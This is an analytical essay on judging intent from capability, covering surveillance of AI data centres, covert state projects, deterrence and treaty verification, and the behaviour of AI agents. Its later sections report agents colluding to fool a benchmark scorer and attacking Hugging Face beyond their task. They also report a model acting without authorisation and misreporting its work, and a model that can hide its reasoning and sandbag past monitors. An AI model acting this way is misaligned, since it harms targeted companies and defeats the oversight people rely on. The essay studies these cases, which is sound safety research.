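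Satellite images did not reveal that a rival company had taken over all the site's chips. On 15 June, they showed no major change since February except some new solar panels. Someone relying on such images might also have been misled the previous September, when the site's estimated capacity fell by about a quarter because xAI was replacing cooling equipment. The capacity returned within two months.

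Even if analysts knew that the chips in Memphis serve customers, they still couldn't tell what Anthropic intends, because it could move customers' requests to Memphis and use its chips elsewhere for research. They would have to know how a developer divides all its compute, and the developer could change that division quickly. A data centre also has no part that is useful only for automating research, whereas the pontoons that Arda sent to the river were useful mainly for crossing it.

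### Evidence that might separate the uses

Outsiders could learn more from the share of compute that a developer keeps for its own researchers. This test extends the reasoning about costly signals, and nobody has established how well it works. A company that turned away paying customers to give its researchers more chips would presumably expect a great deal from the research. But outsiders seldom know the share. Epoch AI often cannot tell which company is using a site, because developers keep many of their rental agreements secret.

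A company might also use models internally that are far better than those it sells. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a forum essay, argues that if automated research could produce extremely powerful systems within months, companies might want to do it in secret. The essay also gives reasons to think they couldn't. They may need customers' interactions to train their best models, foreign intelligence agencies would probably find out, and the more people know about the work, the more likely one of them is to talk. Even if outsiders discovered an unreleased model, the developer might have an ordinary reason for not releasing it, such as unfinished safety testing or the expense of offering it to millions of users.

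Unusual security is ambiguous for similar reasons. It could indicate a secret state project, but any developer with a valuable model has reason to protect it from thieves. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes what such a project would require, including servers with no outside connection, components from a verified supply chain, and staff vetting even stricter than the Manhattan Project's. Foreign analysts might notice if dozens of well-known researchers stopped publishing and applied for security clearances.

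State control of a data centre would show that a government considered it important, but the government might only be trying to protect it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a national project built with parts from existing suppliers could end up with Chinese surveillance or sabotage devices in its data centres. A government that took this risk seriously would want control over supplies and staff whatever it planned to do with the chips.

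A hidden site would probably be the strongest evidence. A company serving customers has little commercial reason to put its servers in a disused mine with a private power supply, since this would raise its costs and make repairs harder. Hardening a known site against attack is weaker evidence, because a government that feared sabotage would do it too.

All of these are proposals. The published tests described below measure whether observers can find a data centre, so they cannot show how reliably any of these signs predicts what its owner will do.

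### When the developer announces its aim

Some AI developers publish their intentions, whereas military analysts look for secret ones. OpenAI, for example, has set itself a target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Outsiders still have to judge whether OpenAI means what it says, whether it can meet the target, and how much progress it has made.

The announcement alone is weak evidence of what a company intends, because an ambitious goal can attract investors and recruits, and the company may suffer little for missing the date. In Fearon's terms, the announcement ties the company's hands only if somebody would punish it for backing down. Developers have also exaggerated things that are easier to check than research. When Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt, an Epoch AI satellite image suggested that the site had only about 350 MW of cooling, according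 to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. In November 2026, Epoch AI's estimate was still slightly below the figure he had claimed.

OpenAI's data centres make its target of building an automated researcher somewhat more credible, because a company without enormous computing capacity could hardly attempt it. But OpenAI would need much of the same capacity just to serve more customers. Evidence about the research itself, such as independent tests of how much work its systems can complete without human help, would be more useful. Outsiders should decide in advance what counts as an automated researcher, or the company could meet its target by choosing an easy definition.

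A developer that states its goal openly might still conceal that it is a year ahead of schedule. Governments that want warning of automated research may therefore need direct evidence of progress more than evidence of intention.

### Whether China is racing towards general AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means systems that match or exceed human abilities across a wide range of tasks. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. That recommendation makes most sense if China is also racing to build AGI.

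There is some evidence that China is pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI). The founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, has named AGI as his company's goal. The Chinese state is also directing the construction of computing capacity. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes a national project that aimed to reach 300 exaflops, or 300 billion billion calculations a second, in 2025. *America's Superintelligence Project* considers China a genuine competitor because the country has the talent, the energy and, for now, access to chips.

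Much of this evidence concerns what China could do, and the rest has other explanations. A private founder's ambition is not the same as a government plan. A national computing network can run hospitals, factories and surveillance systems as well as train models. Smuggling shows that Chinese buyers want more advanced chips than they can legally get, but they would want those chips for ordinary commercial services too.

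The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's later paper *Two Loops* (2026) argues that China is using freely available models and its huge manufacturing base to reinforce each other. The open models need less compute to deploy, factories that adopt them generate valuable data, and China could build a lasting advantage from that data even if American controls kept it short of the best chips. This looks more like a plan for industrial dominance than a race to AGI. Publishing models also fits poorly with a secret race, because it lets competitors study them. The two aims are compatible, however, since a developer could publish its current models while working towards AGI.

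China's known data centres do not resolve the dispute. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia had 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents by August 2026. Colossus 2 has between five and six times the power but about fourteen times the compute, because Huawei's chips deliver less compute per watt. An analyst who compared the two sites by electricity alone would greatly overestimate the Chinese site's computing capacity.

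A small buildup is much weaker evidence against great ambition in China's case than it would normally be, because American export controls limit what China can buy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that Huawei could multiply its chip production by a hundred by 2027 and still make less than half as much computing power as Nvidia. It adds that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unreliable. A government determined to reach AGI and one interested mainly in AI for factories might therefore have similar data centres today.

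China's computing capacity is also an imperfect guide to what it can achieve in AI. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) describes DeepSeek's appearance as a strategic shock to American policymakers, who had assumed that China could not produce globally competitive AI at scale.

If chips are scarce in China, giving a large share of them to one laboratory means taking them from factories, cloud companies and local governments. A Chinese decision to do this would therefore be better evidence of a race than another large data centre, though it would not show whether the laboratory was working on AGI or on a military system. American officials may not be able to see such a decision. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs better information to know how China is using its compute, and proposes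 a "know your customer" scheme to help supply it.

The answer matters because an American crash programme could create the race it was meant to win, which is the security dilemma again.

### The proposal to deter dangerous projects

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) to manage this rivalry by deterrence. They expect that a state close to building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would alarm its rivals into sabotaging the project. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival might begin with covert sabotage, go on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. If every state expected this response, none would try to build superintelligence alone. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing a dynamic that may soon exist, and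 do not advocate attacks.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds deterrence more attractive than a race because deterrence would slow both sides down. But it questions how vulnerable a well-funded, state-backed project would be to cyberattack. AI may improve defences and surveillance so much that covert sabotage becomes infeasible. States would then have only missiles to threaten each other with, which the paper considers dangerously unstable.

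Deterrence also requires states to recognise a dangerous project, and they can't do that from the size of a data centre. In 2025, a rival could have decided that Colossus 1 was part of an American bid for superintelligence and wrecked its cooling system. A year later, a different company was in fact using the facility to answer customers' questions. A rival could also miss a real project if the important advance were a better training method, because the developer might need no new building and could spread the work over many ordinary sites.

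Under nuclear deterrence, a state had to detect missiles in flight, or at least count silos. A state practising MAIM would have the harder task of judging what another country's researchers were about to achieve. It would also have to act before they succeeded, when the evidence was still ambiguous. Justifying sabotage would take stronger evidence than justifying a diplomatic question or a request for an inspection.

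The threat of attack would also weaken the evidence. A country that expected attacks on its data centres would have good reason to bury them, guard them and conceal their purpose, even if it used them only for commerce. Hidden sites would then be a less reliable sign of a dangerous project at the time when states most needed a reliable one.

### Finding a covert project

Researchers have mostly studied whether a state could hide a large number of chips, which is an easier question than what the state intends to do with them. Much of their work assumes an international agreement that limits AI development and requires states to declare their data centres. Under such an agreement, a hidden site would be a violation whatever its purpose, so inspectors would not have to infer the owner's intentions.

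Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for such agreements. They concluded that inspectors could probably control declared facilities, and that governments could probably track new chips from the few factories able to make them. Finding chips that already exist would be harder, and would become impractical as smaller facilities came to matter.

The reason is again cooling. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW and needs large cooling towers or chillers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit in a shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units. Electricity records have a similar weakness, because cryptocurrency mines and some factories also draw steady power all day. American officials have identified 137 such mines.

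The 10 MW limit rests on one test. Joshua Clymer built a classifier to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every facility above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below it. This shows that detection at that scale is possible, but success on known data centres does not show how many warehouses the classifier would mistake for data centres across a whole country. The owners of the data centres in the sample also had not tried to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a determined state might conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult. They also concede that intelligence agencies may have better methods than those published.

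Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculate that a data center with 100,000 H100s would need about 130 MW, which a reactor like those on some aircraft carriers could supply without a grid connection. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a seabed site of that size is technically feasible, but that the frequent repairs a large training run needs would be extremely difficult. Observers would have their best chance of finding a seabed site during construction or maintenance, by watching cable-laying ships and fabrication yards. An underground site would be much easier to repair, and its builders could disguise the digging as mining.

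Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest combining images with inspections, social media posts and records from companies that supply other data-centre equipment. They warn that these methods could not easily detect a well-hidden site with good security, or a developer that trained one model across many small sites. Scher and Thiergart add spies, whistleblowers and staff interviews, which they think governments could use within a year. Photographs of a site's cooling towers can't show what a covert project is for, but people who work on it might know.

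A more optimistic modelled estimate, reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, is that the United States and China could track down 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose Plan A scenario has the two governments agree to control the chips. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. Even if the estimate is right, the remaining 1.5 per cent of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count would be about 300,000, more than Anthropic gained at Colossus 1.

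Inspectors could learn most about intentions if they could check what declared chips were doing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme involves installing special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and building another data centre that both sides trust, where they could check computations without exposing each other's secrets. Inspectors could then tell whether a facility like Colossus 1 was training a model or serving customers, but only if its owner let them install the equipment.

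## Capability and intent in AI systems

Even an inspector who knew what every chip in a data centre was computing would not know how the finished model would behave. Some models now work as *agents*, which carry out long tasks using software tools with little supervision, and can take steps that nobody asked for. Their developers face a version of Grabo's problem with their own products, because they can measure much of what a model can do but have to infer what it will do.

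### Testing what a system can do and what it tends to do

In a capability test, the testers try to get the best performance they can from a model. They give it good tools, often switch off the safeguards that would make it refuse, and count its successes. A test of *propensity* measures what an AI system tends to do when it is able to. The testers give the model an opportunity to break a rule, without telling it to, and count how often it does.

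OpenAI ran both capability and propensity tests on GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model got a perfect score on a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The company worried that some of the material might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a second set from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one propensity test, an automatic reviewer had just blocked an action in a simulated office task. The model could stop, look for a safer way, try much the same thing again or try to get round the reviewer, and Astra never did the last of these.

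A single success proves that a model has a capability, while a failure may mean only that the testers chose the wrong tools or that the model held back. In tests of propensity, one violation shows that the model will sometimes break a rule, but a test that finds no violations covers only the situations the testers thought of.

### What "intent" can mean for software

A system can be said to have an intention if some goal explains what it does across different situations and predicts what it will do in new ones. In this sense a chess program intends to protect its queen, and an opponent who assumes so will predict its moves better. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. It covers beliefs as well, since a chess program can act on a mistaken evaluation of its position. We can therefore ask what a model intends without first deciding whether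 it is conscious.

One objection to attributing intent to an AI agent is that doing so reads human motives into software. Language models learn from human writing, so an agent may write that it wants to help its peers regardless of what caused its behaviour. It may be repeating behaviour that training rewarded for producing high scores.

A goal is worth attributing to an AI system if it predicts the system's behaviour better than the alternatives, whatever is going on inside. But this standard limits what analysts may claim. A human motive brings many other expectations with it. A burglar who wants money, for example, also wants to avoid the police. Analysts can't assume that a model with one goal also has the others a human would have, so they have to check each expectation separately.

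### The decisions on Astra

OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, defines a level of cyber capability called Critical. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks on many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level for Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI made Astra the first model to receive the designation.

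Neither condition covers what the model is inclined to do, so the designation resembles an estimate under the old capabilities-only rule. Because of the designation, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and at first offered the most advanced cyber functions only to a small group of testers. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company designed the added safety work to stop both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. OpenAI also relied on evidence of conduct when it decided that it could release Astra, which it described as its most aligned model to date.

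OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but dropped the plan in late September because of the model's conduct. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* stresses that the model's greater power was not the only problem. The model also sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", as quoted by Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

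Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become less likely to give up before finishing a task. Jain described a trade-off between making an agent persistent and keeping it within its limits. This makes the overstepping easier to explain without a hostile aim, because a more persistent agent may treat a missing permission as one more obstacle. These press accounts all draw on one *Wall Street Journal* report and give no failure rates, so outsiders can't tell how much worse the model was.

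Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. GPT-6.2 also meets the Critical threshold. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that it omits obstacles from descriptions of its work more often than GPT-6 Astra does. That sounds like a milder form of one of the faults in GPT-6.1, but a comparison with GPT-6 can't show whether OpenAI improved on that model, which it shelved.

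### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

The most detailed public attempt to infer the motives of AI agents concerns an attack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can attack a program through one specified flaw. Each agent was supposed to work alone. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets can't be attacked through the specified flaw, and many agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face.

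Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They examined more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR states that it noted any omission important to the report's conclusions.

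METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of finding each other, they had worked out how to produce the expected answers, and they could have passed by simply submitting them. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark and believed that the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up such a check. The agents' conduct makes sense only in light of that false belief, much as Russia's small invasion force in 2022 made sense only if its leaders expected Ukraine to collapse.

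The main rival explanation was that the agents wanted to steal solutions to their tasks. METR had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labeled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. It also labeled 66 as wanting shared infrastructure or credentials, 44 as exploring opportunistically, 25 as following another agent's assignment and 21 as helping their peers. When limited to one main reason per agent, it labeled about 60 as interested in the scorer and about 30 in solutions or records. METR thought these two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want the records to learn about the scorer.

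The agents' conduct supports METR's reading better than these counts do. For about a day and a half before the attack, most of their messages were about how to deceive the scorer, and many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. An agent that only wanted answers had little reason to go to Hugging Face for them.

The agents' conduct also counts against the simplest explanation, that each was maximising its own score. METR saw no agents free-riding on the work of others. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own task but give the others useful information. This looks like altruism, and several agents called it that, but many of the volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own chances, so they had little to lose. At least one agent abandoned a risky experiment because it might lose more than it gained. Training may also partly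 explain the behaviour. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have treated other agents' requests as instructions.

METR called its answers preliminary and was less confident in them than in its findings about simpler incidents. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to have GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents involved, read most of them. The model made mistakes, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and may have lied, though the investigators found no instance of lying. They also did not have time to inspect the classification of the 100 agents. The percentages therefore deserve little weight, but the general conclusion is more secure because it fits what the agents spent their time on.

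That conclusion explains one episode but does not establish a general propensity. METR had earlier proposed, according to The Decoder, that investigators also ask whether agents would have done worse under different circumstances, but the agreement with OpenAI left that question out. The transcripts also came only from agents that had used the message board, so they can't show what agents with impossible tasks did if those agents never found the board.

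### Conduct and written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. It resembles the minutes of a cabinet meeting and can settle questions that actions leave open. One agent wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it," and then carried on. Someone who saw only the agents' actions might have supposed that they thought the attack was part of the exercise. METR found many agents that recognised they were exceeding their task and none that concluded the attack was allowed, though it checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this. In the full set, it found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

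The agents' reasoning also shows how comparing them to people would mislead. People who knew they were breaking into a company would normally worry about being caught, but these agents often wrote about getting past automatic checks and very rarely about hiding from people.

Neither kind of record is complete. Most of the transcripts lacked some activity, and about 7 per cent contained actions or results that the agents had falsified, all apparently as small tests. A good enough falsification might have gone unnoticed. A chain of thought, like a report from a source in Arda's cabinet, is most useful when an analyst can compare it with what the system did.

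A model's written reasoning may also leave out what matters most. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform undetected, and it sometimes completed acts of sabotage that OpenAI's monitors missed. The company found no sign that Astra was hiding coded messages in ordinary-looking text, and thought the risk might be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

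OpenAI points out that these results come largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. The results therefore show mainly that Astra has the capability to hide its reasoning, and leave open whether it tends to do so. They still reduce the value of reassuring reasoning as evidence. Finding no plan in a model's reasoning is a negative indication only if the model could not have concealed one; otherwise it is closer to a lack of information. OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

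### When a model recognises the test

A model's behaviour in a test is also weaker evidence if the model can tell it is being tested. In September 2025 Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, and OpenAI published a joint study of covert actions, such as secretly withholding information relevant to a task. They trained models to reason about rules against deception, and the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models often wrote that they were probably being evaluated. The researchers found evidence that this awareness made covert actions less common, so part of the improvement might disappear in ordinary use.

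In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. He infers that later versions will always recognise them unless OpenAI changes course, but the finding doesn't support so strong a claim. The newer model may also recognise evaluations no more often than earlier models did, and only mention them more often.

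Clean test runs are weaker evidence of a model's intentions if the model may have recognised the test. Suppose, for illustration, that testers see a 20 per cent chance that a model is willing to break its limits, and think a willing model would do so in 60 per cent of runs. Twenty clean runs would then almost rule out that the model is willing. Now suppose a willing model has an 80 per cent chance of recognising this particular test, in which case it would behave well in every run. Twenty clean runs would then lower the estimate only from 20 to about 17 per cent, and another thousand would hardly change it.

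### Where the military comparison fails

Grabo could count on preparations that took weeks and disturbed the civilian economy. An AI system may need no such preparations, because the hardware is already running and the skills are already in the model. The agents set up their main message board late on 8 July. Early on 11 July one of them found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and that day the share of established board members taking part in the attack rose from about a fifth to more than nine-tenths. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the attack a week after it occurred. In September a monitoring system alerted the company 15 minutes after a different agent had reached an outside chatbot, and staff stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

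There was a warning sign before the July attack. On 4 July, earlier agents overloaded a shared system. OpenAI investigated and replaced the system, which erased the messages the agents had left. It restarted its experiments on 7 July, and the new agents were communicating within a day. The preparations were visible only in computer logs, and there was little time to act on them.

Copies of a model can also act together in a way that soldiers can't. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were instances of a single research model. They often understood each other's cryptic messages at once and took up work that others had left unfinished. If 700 copies join an attack, they are not 700 independent pieces of evidence of a propensity, because they share the same training and read the same messages. A test of one agent on its own may also fail to predict what a group will do.

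The last difference helps the analyst, because a developer can put a model back in the same situation many times and change one detail. Nobody could rerun August 1968 to see what the Soviet Union would have done if Dubček had been more accommodating. OpenAI built a simulation from the hardest ExploitGym tasks and left the surrounding systems open to attack. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked those systems in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did.

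But a rerun tests only the situation its designers chose. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran different simulations and found Astra *more* likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers, Mint reports. Astra may behave differently in the two situations, or it may have recognised only one of them as a test. OpenAI has deactivated the research model behind most of the July attack, so it can't be tested for now, and METR was unable to ask it any questions.
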